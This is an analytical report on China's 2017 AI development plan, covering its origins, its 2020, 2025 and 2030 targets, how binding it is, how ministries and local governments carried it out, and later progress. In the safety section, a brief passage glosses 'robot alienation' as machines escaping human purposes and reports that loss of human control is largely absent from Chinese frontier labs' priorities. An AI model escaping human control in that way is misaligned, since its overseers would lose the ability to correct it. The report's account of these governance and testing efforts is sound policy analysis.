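# China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and how far it binds Beijing

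## What did China promise in 2017, and who approved it?

The Chinese government published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan) on 20 July 2017. It covers research, industry, education, law, public services and defence, and sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The plan became famous for its 2030 goal, which is for Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall and for China to become a main world centre of AI innovation.

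The plan came from the State Council, China's cabinet, which is headed by the premier (Li Keqiang in 2017). The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, ranks above it and holds the real power. Xi Jinping heads that committee. The 2017 plan is separate from China's five-year plans for economic and social policy, though its three dates fall at the ends of the 13th, 14th and 15th of them. Five-year plans cover far more and change with circumstances. The 15th (2026 to 2030), for example, responds to American chip export controls with a national network for pooling scarce computing power, according to Schaefer in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on that plan.

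The 2030 goal may also make China more reluctant to sign a frontier limit, which some proposals for controlling AI include. A frontier limit is an agreed restriction on building or releasing the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as a ceiling on training computation or a halt above a set capability. Political scientists use the term audience cost for the political harm to a leader who publicly commits to something and then doesn't do it. But China would want strong AI for its economy and armed forces even without a target date, so the dated goal can explain only part of any reluctance in Beijing.

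### From a proposal to a State Council document

Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave the official account of the plan's origins at a press briefing on 21 July 2017 (transcript, State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016, he said, Xu Kuangdi, an engineer and former mayor of Shanghai, and other academicians (members of China's national academies) proposed that the country launch a major AI research programme. The central leadership quickly took up the idea and decided on both a national plan and a large state research project. The science ministry, the planning commission (formally the National Development and Reform Commission) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan with other agencies, under the direct leadership of Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part, some of them from companies. The Politburo Standing Committee and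 an executive meeting of the State Council then each considered and approved the text.

Others besides Xu's group were asking too. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016) ("Suggestions on developing China's AI technology and industry"), a policy proposal published in a Chinese science journal that year, opened with the match. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016) reports that in August Tan Tieniu, vice president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, called for a plan to guide AI research over the next decade or longer. Li Meng did not mention AlphaGo at the briefing, so it is only a reasonable guess that the match influenced Xu's group.

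The government already had a three-year plan for AI before 2017. CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the industry. In the Chinese text, *"互联网+"人工智能三年行动实施方案*, officials aimed to bring China's overall AI technology and industry in step with the rest of the world by 2018, and to build a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. The 2017 plan sets a slightly different target, to match the world's *advanced* level by 2020. The date for catching up had therefore moved from 2018 to 2020 before the first deadline arrived.

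Much of the plan's scientific content came from the Academy of Engineering, where the computer scientist Pan Yunhe had set out a programme called "AI 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) listed five lines of work: intelligence from big data, crowd intelligence over the internet, "cross-media" systems that combine text, sound and images, hybrids of human and machine, and autonomous systems such as unmanned vehicles. The 2017 plan includes the same five among the theories and technologies in which China should make important progress by 2020.

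The double approval gives the goal more weight, because a ministry can issue a plan that the top leaders have barely noticed. The Party's seven most senior men considered this plan, by Li's account, and the cabinet issued it under its own name as document No. 35 of 2017, dated 8 July. Li also said that Xi had sent written instructions on AI several times, telling officials to seize the initiative in the field. Li is the source for all of this, and he had good reason to stress high-level support because he was presenting his own ministry's work. But it would have been odd for him to invent it on the record a day after the plan was published.

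Approving the plan did not mean writing every phrase in it. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan into English, thought the science bureaucracy had shaped it throughout. In their accompanying commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, they argued that the science ministry was losing influence and that AI gave it a way to stay relevant, which would explain why the plan ties AI to virtually every other notable research programme. They also judged that some passages were included to placate rival agencies. Unlike the Moon landing, which had a single clear objective, the plan looked to them like a long wish list. They nevertheless thought that officials had spent real political capital on drafting it and that considerable resources would follow. The 2030 goal is unlikely to be bureaucratic padding, because it heads the targets and Li recited it in his opening remarks.

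### The three steps

The full Chinese text of the State Council's plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), divides its goals into three steps. Each step has a general aim, a target size for the core AI industry (the official category for firms that make AI products and services) and a larger target for the related industries that AI is supposed to help grow.

| By | Technology | Economy | Law and safety | Core industry, yuan | Related industries, yuan |
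|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | AI an important new source of growth | First ethical norms and rules in some areas | Above 150 billion | Above 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | AI the main force behind industrial upgrading | First body of AI law; ability to assess and control AI safety | Above 400 billion | Above 5 trillion |
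| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications overall world-leading; China a main world centre of AI innovation | Clear results in an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | A fuller body of law, ethical norms and policy | Above 1 trillion | Above 10 trillion |

*China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, converted the targets for the core industry to about $22 billion for 2020 and $59 billion for 2025, at the exchange rate of the time. The government's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), put the 2030 target at $147.8 billion. To hit all three targets exactly, the core industry would have to grow by a little over 20% a year from 2020 to 2030, which is fast but not outlandish for a young industry.

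The money targets and the technology targets measure different things. A country could sell a trillion yuan's worth of AI products a year and still lag in research, or lead in research with a much smaller industry. The State Council also left both industrial categories undefined in the plan, so whoever calculates the totals has some freedom over what to include.

The drafters gave much of the work to companies. One of the plan's four basic principles is that the market should dominate, with firms choosing their own technical routes. Li said the state would handle the core, large-scale and forward-looking parts of the new research project and that the rest should go to business. The project became the sixteenth on a list of large state research projects running to 2030, after the fifteen named in the 13th five-year plan. Creemers and Triolo's group doubted that government scientists and planners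 would lead in practice, since private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They expected the momentum of those companies to put China among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030, perhaps with little help from a government plan.

### Reading the 2030 sentence

The goal in the Chinese text is for AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall (*zongti*), and for China to become a main or major world (*shijie zhuyao*) centre of AI innovation. The words *zongti* and *zhuyao* have caused problems in English translations.

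*Zongti* is the easier one, and translators have mostly left it out. *Full Translation*, by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), which most English-language writers use, omits it from the 2030 sentence. So does the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' rival translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). A short summary by China Justice Observer (2017), a website on Chinese law, keeps it in the wording China "will generally be world-leading".

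The word "overall" matters because the goals rise at each stage. China was to match the advanced level by 2020, lead in *some* technologies and applications by 2025, and lead *overall* by 2030. The 2030 goal therefore requires more than a handful of strong specialities, but not a lead in every area. If China were ahead in robotics, computer vision and industrial applications but somewhat behind in chips or in one class of model, an official could still reasonably call its overall level world-leading.

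Chinese officials were evidently willing to use "world-leading" for a level that several countries share, so the phrase does not require every rival to be behind. In the same document, the State Council described Chinese speech and image recognition as already world-leading in 2017, when Google and Microsoft were also among the best at both. Li said much the same at the briefing and added machine translation, while placing China as a whole in the world's first tier.

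*Zhuyao* is harder. Chinese has no articles, so the grammar leaves open whether China should become *a* major centre or *the* primary one, and the English versions went in every direction:

- The translation by Creemers and colleagues has "the world's primary AI innovation center", and OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, an entry in that organisation's policy database, follows the same reading.
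- CGTN's report has "premier".
- The Foundation for Law and International Affairs has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world", which is hardly English and could mean either.
- The government's own summary has merely "a global innovation center".
- The state news agency's report, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), has "a major center for AI innovation".

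Two Chinese state outlets, writing a day apart, disagreed about how much their government had promised. The question was never quite settled. Seven years later, Xinhua's *China Accelerates AI Development to Build AI Innovation Center* (2024) again used the definite article, in "the world's major AI innovation center".

The plan's other uses of *zhuyao* give some help. The closest parallel is in its opening pages, where the same two words, *shijie zhuyao*, appear before "developed countries" and can only mean the world's major developed countries, of which there are many. But the 2025 step makes AI the *zhuyao* force behind industrial upgrading, and there "the main" is the natural translation. Other passages set modest goals for China, with its AI ranking in the world's front rows and having "important" influence on international research. Yet the phrase after the one about influence has China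 occupying the commanding heights of the technology.

"A main centre" looks like the better reading, though the evidence doesn't prove it. The English wording from Xinhua and the government site also supports this reading, but it deserves less weight because both were writing for foreigners in a week when officials were keen to reassure them.

If the promise is to be a main centre, China can keep it by its own efforts, even if the United States holds a comparable position. Being the primary centre also depends on how other countries perform, so Beijing could do everything in the plan and still fail because American companies did better. English commentary has leaned towards this second reading and sometimes gone further. Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of trade policy measures, summarised the goal as becoming the "unquestioned world leader", which has no basis in either half of the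 sentence.

A reporter from Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked Li Meng what the plan meant for America's dominance in AI. Li replied that China had not issued the plan to challenge any country. He said China had based it on a judgement about where the technology was heading and on what its economy and society needed.

A vice-minister would say that to the foreign press whether or not it was true. The plan's language is more combative. It calls AI a new focus of international competition, seeks a first-mover advantage for China, and includes command and decision-making among the military uses. But it does not name the United States or any other rival, and most of its pages concern hospitals, courts, farms, traffic, care for the elderly and similar matters. In the translators' commentary, Rogier Creemers thought it an error to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination,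 because it was meant to address problems at home. Elsa Kania, in the same commentary, put more stress on competition and thought China might surpass the United States. These views are compatible, because a government can want both better hospitals and a stronger army from the same technology, with or without a 2030 deadline.

### What kind of AI the drafters had in mind

A reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV also asked Li what was new about "new generation" AI. Li said the term mainly meant AI built on big data, along with some methods inspired by brain science. He then placed it in a sequence of three stages. "Weak" AI improves particular functions with existing techniques. "Strong" AI comes very close to human intelligence, and Li said it would need breakthroughs in brain science and that international opinion generally expected it only around 2050. "Super" AI would come after that.

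The goal's date is twenty years earlier than the one its presenter gave for human-like AI. Pan was even more cautious, writing in 2016 that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. When Li listed the new AI industries that the plan would support, he named pattern and face recognition, intelligent robots and vehicles, virtual reality, smart devices and components for connected sensors. This was the data-driven AI of 2017, and the 2030 goal was a promise to be very good at it. Nothing in the plan or at the briefing suggests that the leaders who approved the goal thought they were entering a race to build a machine as capable as a person.

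The plan contains a few hints of a larger ambition. A box of research topics includes mathematical models for data-driven general AI, the plan's only mention of general AI. Elsewhere, the drafters hoped for human-machine hybrids whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human intelligence, and for software that, like a chatbot, could understand and generate language across many styles and subjects. But these are single lines in a very long document, among dozens of others on subjects such as quantum computing and smart logistics.

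The goal still bears on frontier AI, because "world-leading" is a relative standard that moves with the field. If the world's best AI in 2030 consists of general-purpose systems that nobody in the State Council foresaw, then leading the world in AI will include leading, or nearly leading, in those systems. But the leadership made no decision specifically about such systems in 2017. An official who wanted to treat them separately, with their own rules, could truthfully point out that the plan had put them decades away.

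### Safety and control

The 2017 plan also repeatedly requires AI to stay safe and controllable. In the opening section, the State Council told officials to take the risks seriously while developing AI vigorously, and to keep that development "safe, reliable, and controllable" (translation by Creemers and colleagues). One of the targets for 2025 is the ability to assess and control AI safety. In a later passage, the plan calls for monitoring and early warning, supervision of the whole process from algorithm design to product use, and tougher penalties for companies that misuse data or invade privacy.

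The Chinese word here, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and the translators switch between the two. Most of the dangers the plan considered were ordinary. It told regulators to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. At the briefing, a reporter asked Li about a Baidu driverless car that had caused controversy by driving on a Beijing ring road. Li said that AI's effects on the economy and society were on the whole controllable.

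Two clauses go further. One commits China to take an active part in the global governance of AI, study shared problems such as "robot alienation" (a literal translation of a phrase that probably means machines escaping human purposes), and deepen cooperation on international rules. The other instructs officials to keep AI development itself, not just its applications, within safe and controllable bounds. The State Council did not say where those bounds lie or what should happen if the pursuit of a world-leading level conflicted with them. The plan does not provide for a ceiling or a pause, but it does provide for regular assessment and adjustment as the technology changes.

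## How firmly does a State Council plan bind Chinese officials?

The 2017 plan has little legal force. It is a policy document, so the legislature never voted on it, no court enforces it, and it sets no penalty for missing a target. It has more political force, because officials depend on their superiors for their jobs, and they learned from the plan that the Politburo Standing Committee cared about AI. They therefore had to show that they were doing something about AI, but no particular official was responsible for making China the world leader by 2030.

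### Where the plan ranks

Chinese leaders set goals in several kinds of document, which differ greatly in weight. The list below runs roughly from highest to lowest formal rank.

| Document | Who adopts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Law on National Development Plans, 2026 |
| Party Congress report | About 2,300 Party delegates, every five years | Xi's report of October 2017 |
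| Central Committee decision | About 200 senior Party officials | The Party's recommendations for each five-year plan |
| Five-year plan outline | The National People's Congress, from a State Council draft | The 15th outline, for 2026 to 2030 |
| State Council plan | The State Council | The 2017 plan |
| Ministry action plan | One or more ministries | The industry ministry's AI plan for 2018 to 2020 |

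The top of the table is a little misleading, because the Party decides what becomes law. The legislature has never voted down an agenda item at its annual session, as Jamie Horsley points out in Czin and Pearson's *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Brookings Institution. In practice, state documents add detail to the direction set in Party documents. Xi's report to the Party Congress, three months after the 2017 plan came out, mentioned AI as a way to raise economic productivity, according to Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a study for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. That mention outranks the whole 2017 plan, though it sets no deadline.

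Since March 2026, a law has governed five-year plans and how they relate to the plans below them. It is China's first law on the subject and mostly codifies existing practice, according to *NPC 2026* (2026) by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. Officials previously relied on long-standing custom and some written rules, including a joint opinion that the Party and the State Council issued in 2018. The law is therefore a fair guide to how the system already worked, although it did not exist when officials drafted the 2017 plan.

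*Law on National Development Plans* (Wei 2026) compares the law's final text with its three earlier drafts. Article 4 requires every other plan, including "special plans" for particular fields, to follow the five-year plan. The law does not name the 2017 AI plan, but a national plan for a single technology fits best as a special plan. Article 24 requires the government to base special plans on the five-year plan and allows it to adjust them when appropriate, under its own rules.

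Changing a five-year plan is much harder. The State Council has to propose the change after an evaluation, get the consent of the Party's central leadership, and win a vote in the legislature's Standing Committee. It must then publish the change and report it to the next full session of the legislature. Central government money also goes first to the five-year plan's main tasks. A goal in the five-year outline is therefore much better protected than one that appears only in a State Council plan. A new five-year plan that treated AI differently would also take precedence over the 2017 plan, even if no one repealed the 2017 plan.

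The Standing Committee's approval in 2017 complicates this a little. The State Council would be unlikely to drop the 2030 goal without consulting the members who approved it, or their successors. But it would consult them out of political prudence, and doing so would not require a public vote or an announcement.

The new law may also show how loosely officials followed national plans before. Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, has argued that the law will curb arbitrary local deviations by making local and sector plans strictly subordinate to the national one, according to *Two Sessions*, a consultancy's analysis of the law. He would have had little reason to say this if local governments had followed the plans closely.

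### Binding and expected targets

Since the 11th five-year plan (2006 to 2010), Chinese planners have divided their main indicators into binding and expected targets. Officials are accountable for meeting the binding targets. Expected targets are outcomes the government expects or hopes for, which depend mostly on the decisions of companies and households.

The 15th five-year plan has 20 main indicators, of which eight are binding and twelve expected, according to *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景①* (2026) in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. Five of the binding ones concern the environment, according to the newspaper's *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景④* (2026). These include cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 17% by 2030 and bringing fine-particle pollution in larger cities below 27 micrograms per cubic metre.

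Economic growth is the usual example of an expected target. For 2026 to 2030, the planners gave no number but promised to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and to propose a figure each year according to circumstances. The People's Daily reported that some foreign institutions complained this was vague. Zheng Bei, a deputy head of the planning commission, defended the wording, saying it left room for restructuring and reform. If Chinese leaders can leave the number out of their best-known economic target, they can presumably be flexible about an AI target too.

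The State Council labelled the 2017 plan's targets neither binding nor expected. They resemble expected targets, since they depend on what companies sell, what researchers discover and, for "world-leading", how foreign competitors perform. No AI target appears to have ever been binding. The eight binding targets in the 14th five-year plan (2021 to 2025) covered schooling, energy use, carbon, air, water, forests, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. A provincial governor has some control over most of these, for example by closing a coal plant or planting trees, but can't ensure that researchers make a breakthrough in basic theory.

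### The enforcement clauses

The last part of the 2017 plan, on implementation, tells officials to work "with a spirit of hammering nails" and to "carry out the blueprint to the end", in the translation by Creemers and colleagues. Xi favours both slogans, and they appear in Chinese documents on many subjects, so they are weak evidence of special resolve about AI.

The administrative arrangements were more concrete. The State Council gave overall coordination to an existing committee of senior officials from several agencies, the leading group for reform of the science and technology system. A new AI Plan Implementation Office in the science ministry was to handle the daily work, and a committee of experts was to advise on strategy.

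Officials set up these bodies within months. The office brought in 15 agencies besides the science ministry, and three military organisations had seats on it, according to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay published by the American think tank New America. Pan Yunhe, who had proposed "AI 2.0", chaired the advisory committee. Most of its 27 members were academicians, and five came from companies.

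But the science ministry was poorly placed to run a national programme. It was small, though it controlled most of the central government's research money. The planning commission had wide discretion to give grants to AI companies, and New America ranked it and some other bodies as equally influential. Chinese ministries also hold the same formal rank, so an office inside one can call the others to meetings but can't give them orders.

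The plan also told officials to divide up the tasks, name the agency responsible for each, draw up timetables, and hold annual and mid-term assessments. It did not say who should carry out the assessments or what should happen after a bad result, and it did not require officials to publish the findings. The rules for five-year plans are stricter. Under the 2026 law, the State Council must send a mid-term evaluation to the legislature's Standing Committee, answer the members' comments, and make the results public in a suitable form.

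Even the evaluation of a five-year plan is far from independent. The Party leadership must approve it before the legislature sees it, and Changhao Wei warns, in the collection by Czin and Pearson, that this may produce sanitised versions. If the Party can edit the assessment of a five-year plan, it can edit assessments of the AI plan at least as freely.

The clause on assessments ends by calling for stronger "dynamic adjustment" based on progress on tasks, the completion of intermediate goals and new trends in technology. It was probably meant for research projects and priorities that would need to change as the field did, but it does not exempt the 2030 goal. An official could therefore cite it to argue for revising the goal, though a colleague could cite the blueprint slogan in reply. The clause is more useful than the slogan because it gives grounds for a change.

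In March 2023 the Party dissolved the leading group that was supposed to oversee the 2030 goal, along with several similar bodies, and created a Central Science and Technology Commission above the ministries. The science ministry became the new commission's office but lost some of its own functions, and responsibility for planning high-tech industry passed to the industry ministry. The plan's implementation office had depended on the science ministry for any authority it had, so the change probably weakened it. The reorganisation didn't amend the plan, so the 2030 goal remained in place.

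### From the cabinet to the ministries

The industry ministry produced the most precise follow-up in December 2017, an action plan for 2018 to 2020. The State Council's own technology target for 2020 was a general one, but the ministry asked for things that an engineer could test, as the English version by Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Translation*, shows:

- Chinese speech recognition with an average accuracy of 96% across different settings, and above 92% from five metres away
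- face recognition that identifies people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex, changing scenes
- translation between Chinese and English with an accuracy above 85%
- data-centre chips capable of 128 trillion calculations per second, at more than a trillion per watt
- smart televisions with over 90% of the market

The ministry asked for camera stabilisers on consumer drones to be precise to 0.005 degrees. Targets like these give officials and companies something definite to work on, but none of them measures China's position against other countries. Chinese firms could have met every one and still been behind Google. According to Ding, the ministry had also convened 30 leading companies to help develop the indicators. The companies probably suggested few targets that they expected to miss.

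The education ministry followed in April 2018 with a plan for universities, written expressly to implement the State Council's document and using the same three dates. Universities were to complete the basic system for AI research by 2020 and reach a world-class level in some theory, technology and applications by 2025. By 2030 they were to be the main force in building "the world's main AI innovation centers", according to CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. (The plural is another English version of the disputed phrase.) The ministry told universities to carry out the plan conscientiously while taking their actual situation into account, which left them plenty of room. It also set them many tasks, such as creating AI majors, textbooks and research centres, but completing these would not show whether China was closer to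 leading the world.

The science ministry named a "national team" of companies to build shared platforms. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. All four were already doing this work, and New America observed that officials in Beijing seemed keen to take credit for it.

The first three years therefore had numerical targets, at least for particular products, while the 2030 goal kept its grand wording. Nobody in 2017 could have sensibly specified the AI of 2030, but this meant that officials had precise duties only for the near future.

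### Why local governments joined in

Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan issued AI plans, as did provinces including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Liaoning. Most of these plans repeated the national themes and added some local advantages. Shanghai published its implementation plan in November 2017 and signed an agreement with 15 leading AI organisations the following month. A high-tech zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan (about $30 million) a year for recruitment and innovation.

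Some of this began before the State Council acted. Ding reports that Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. Local leaders had already noticed Beijing's interest in AI, and perhaps also the money that private investors were putting into it. In Ding's view, Chinese AI policy began before the plan, and the central government did not direct the whole effort. Agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, which they could now do in the plan's name.

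Promotion is one reason for local leaders to take part. The Party superiors who appoint them can't easily tell how much a city has contributed to China's world standing in AI, but they can see an industrial park, a signed agreement or a list of new companies. The 2026 planning law makes a similar incentive explicit for five-year plans, whose implementation is now an important reference in judging the performance of regions and departments. The 2017 plan has no such clause, so its effect on careers was informal.

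Money was another reason for local governments to follow the plan. The planning commission had grants to distribute, and the State Council had said it wanted trials and demonstrations whose methods other places could copy. A city with an AI plan could more easily ask for a grant or a trial. A central plan also helped local governments justify using their own subsidies for companies they wanted to attract anyway.

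Sheehan (2018), in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, sees the plan mainly as a signal from the central government, which officials in these local governments then turn into projects and subsidies. Investors can respond to the signal too. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, in the commentary by Creemers and colleagues, saw the plan as further encouragement for the elite money already flowing into high technology.

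This system generates plenty of activity but is rather bad at checking it. In January 2018 the Beijing government announced a major AI park in the outlying district of Mentougou, but New America found no large resources behind it and expected companies to prefer places that already had an AI industry. Announced sums also call for caution. According to Ding, local governments and state companies had by then invested more than $1 billion in Chinese start-ups through special funds. Tianjin alone had announced up to five times as much.

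### What kind of document is it?

The 2017 plan's translators disagreed about it from the start. Creemers saw it as a costly wish list and traced its form to the habits of central planning, in which the leadership identifies the main tension of the age and derives from it smaller problems for officials to solve. AI was supposed to help with many of these at once. Creemers compared this with China's earlier drive to put government and the economy online, which also had many purposes. Internet use grew fast and some companies did extremely well, but poor attention to security and compatibility caused lasting problems.

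Triolo and Webster stressed the science ministry's motives and the lead of private companies, but Elsa Kania took the plan more seriously as a programme. She wrote that the talk of innovation might remain an aspiration if it were only rhetoric, but that the plan came with a detailed agenda, sustained attention and significant funding.

These readings are largely compatible. A ministry can promote a plan for selfish reasons and still get money for it, and a mayor can still learn from a long wish list what his superiors want. The main disagreement is over how much of China's later progress in AI would have happened without the plan.

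Kania thought China might pass the United States, and that view has held up fairly well. By early 2026, the technology analyst Kyle Chan described China as at or near the global frontier in AI, in the collection by Czin and Pearson. The plan also did not peter out, as earlier national pushes on the "internet of things" (2008) and big data (2013) seemed to have done, according to New America. But AI boomed worldwide after 2017, and Chinese companies would have pursued it with or without the plan.

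The evidence on who did the work favours Triolo and Webster, and Ding. Margaret Pearson writes in the same Brookings collection that Beijing now hopes for more "DeepSeek moments" from outside the state. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry in early 2025, started in 2023 and so could not have been on the national team of 2017. Officials assigned that team cars, cities, medical images and speech, but not the large language models that came to dominate the field. If the plan had directed China's progress, one would expect the work that officials assigned to match more closely the work that brought China near the frontier.

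The plan appears to have had some effect. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, a later retrospective from the project that published the translation, credits Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers with remarkable efforts since 2017. It adds that the plan's drafters might admit the targets they set for particular years were "educated guesses". Ding's account fits this record best, and Sheehan's account of local officials explains much of how the plan worked. The plan brought together work already under way, made it respectable to spend public money on more of it, and left the people involved to decide most of what they would do.

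## How much of the goal has been met, and could anyone declare it missed?

China has passed the 2017 plan's final target for its core AI industry, 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about five years early. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said on 5 March 2026 that the industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). It is harder to judge whether China's AI will be "world-leading overall" by 2030, because Chinese developers lead in some fields and trail in others, and the State Council never said how to combine these into an overall judgment.

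### The industry targets

The minister's number was probably an estimate rather than a final count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, had forecast the same 1.2 trillion three months earlier, and the People's Daily put the forecast on its front page. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) estimates the 2024 total at more than 900 billion yuan, up 24% from 2023. That implies roughly 730 billion in 2023, so China had also met its 2025 target of 400 billion at least two years early.

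Another official figure seems to contradict this. In January 2026 CCID, a state think tank, cited industry ministry data that put the core industry at just over 900 billion yuan as of September 2025. CCID probably misdated the figure. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) gives 900 billion as the total for 2024, and September 2025 as the date of the company count. CCID uses September 2025 for both. Even if CCID is right, 900 billion yuan in nine months is a rate of 1.2 trillion a year.

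What CAICT counts matters more. TechNode (2025) reported the institute's breakdown for 2024:

| Part of the industry | Revenue, billion yuan | Growth on 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 54% | 34% |
| Model frameworks | 31.5 | 18% | 3% |
| Applications | 566.5 | 13% | 62% |

AI-powered phones, computers and connected cars drove the applications figure. The part of the industry closest to frontier AI brought in only about 3% of the money, and infrastructure accounted for about three-fifths of the year's growth. Including devices is at least fair by the standards of 2017, since they were on Li Meng's list of new AI industries.

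CAICT's use of revenue also makes the total look large. If CAICT simply adds up revenues, it may count the same chip once when a data centre buys it and again in the price of the centre's services. The government's statisticians measure the wider digital economy by value added, which leaves out what companies buy from one another. *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2025) gives a figure of 14.1 trillion yuan for 2024, or 10.5% of GDP.

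The plan did not define the category, so it is hard to tell whether officials have widened it since 2017. Local figures suggest that the counting varies a good deal. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion. CAICT's national figure for the same year is 900 billion.

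Shanghai's numbers fit even less well. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives more than 550 billion yuan for 2025. It also reports growth of over 30%, so the 2024 figure must have been around 420 billion. Beijing and Shanghai together would then have had about 85% of CAICT's national total, which is hardly credible because Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek all have their headquarters in other cities. Shanghai's figure presumably includes more than the core industry.

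But the result would hold even if the statistics were much too high. If a strict count halved the 2025 figure to 600 billion yuan, China would still have exceeded its 2025 target by 50%, and would need growth of only about 11% a year to reach 1 trillion by 2030.

The target for related industries is not due until 2030. Zheng Shanjie, head of the planning commission, said in March 2026 that AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan by then, according to The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. The 2017 plan gives the same figure for the same year. Perhaps the drafters forecast well, or perhaps officials kept the old figure. The target would be hard to miss, because almost any industry that uses AI could count as related to it.

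Neither the People's Daily nor Xinhua mentioned the 2017 target when they reported the 1.2 trillion. If officials regarded the plan's numbers as promises to the public, they would probably have pointed out that they had kept this one five years early.

### The targets for 2020 and 2025

The 2020 technology target was to be in step with the world's advanced level. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, tested this for academic work by comparing the subjects of Chinese and American AI papers over time. Chinese researchers took up topics later than Americans until 2018, when the lag disappeared. China also published more papers than the United States, but it still did worse on measures of quality, including citations and papers at leading conferences. On this evidence, China met the 2020 target for the direction and quantity of its research and came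 close on quality.

China met the 2025 target of leading in *some* technologies and applications with its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and probably with its robots. The target also asked for major breakthroughs in basic theory, and the case that China achieved those is weaker. The best candidate may be GRPO, a DeepSeek training method that CAICT says has become the most widely used for reinforcement learning in large models. GRPO is important engineering, but it might not count as basic theory under a strict definition.

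China was also supposed to be able to assess and control AI safety by 2025. It has at least built part of what this requires. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from an AI conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo describes a network of specialised institutions for testing AI (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Chinese researchers also overtook Americans in 2025 in the number of papers on responsible AI, which covers alignment, bias and governance, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. But Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. Frontier labs treated safety as complying with rules, and the loss of human control was largely absent from their priorities. An official could claim that China has met this target for ordinary products, but hardly for the most capable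 systems.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

On the most recent measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day when a public proprietary model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model in the comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

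The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a Chinese company releases a better model. Raschka left out China's closed models, which might shorten the lag a little if counted, and American labs' unreleased models, which might lengthen it.

China is clearly ahead in open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi ranked first worldwide in Raschka's comparison, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best proprietary models.

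Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of the best open-weight models since January at four months. The gap has probably narrowed, although the two figures compare slightly different groups of models.

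The lag also depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, British and American government testers tested whether an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K3, could build a working attack from a software flaw it was given (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

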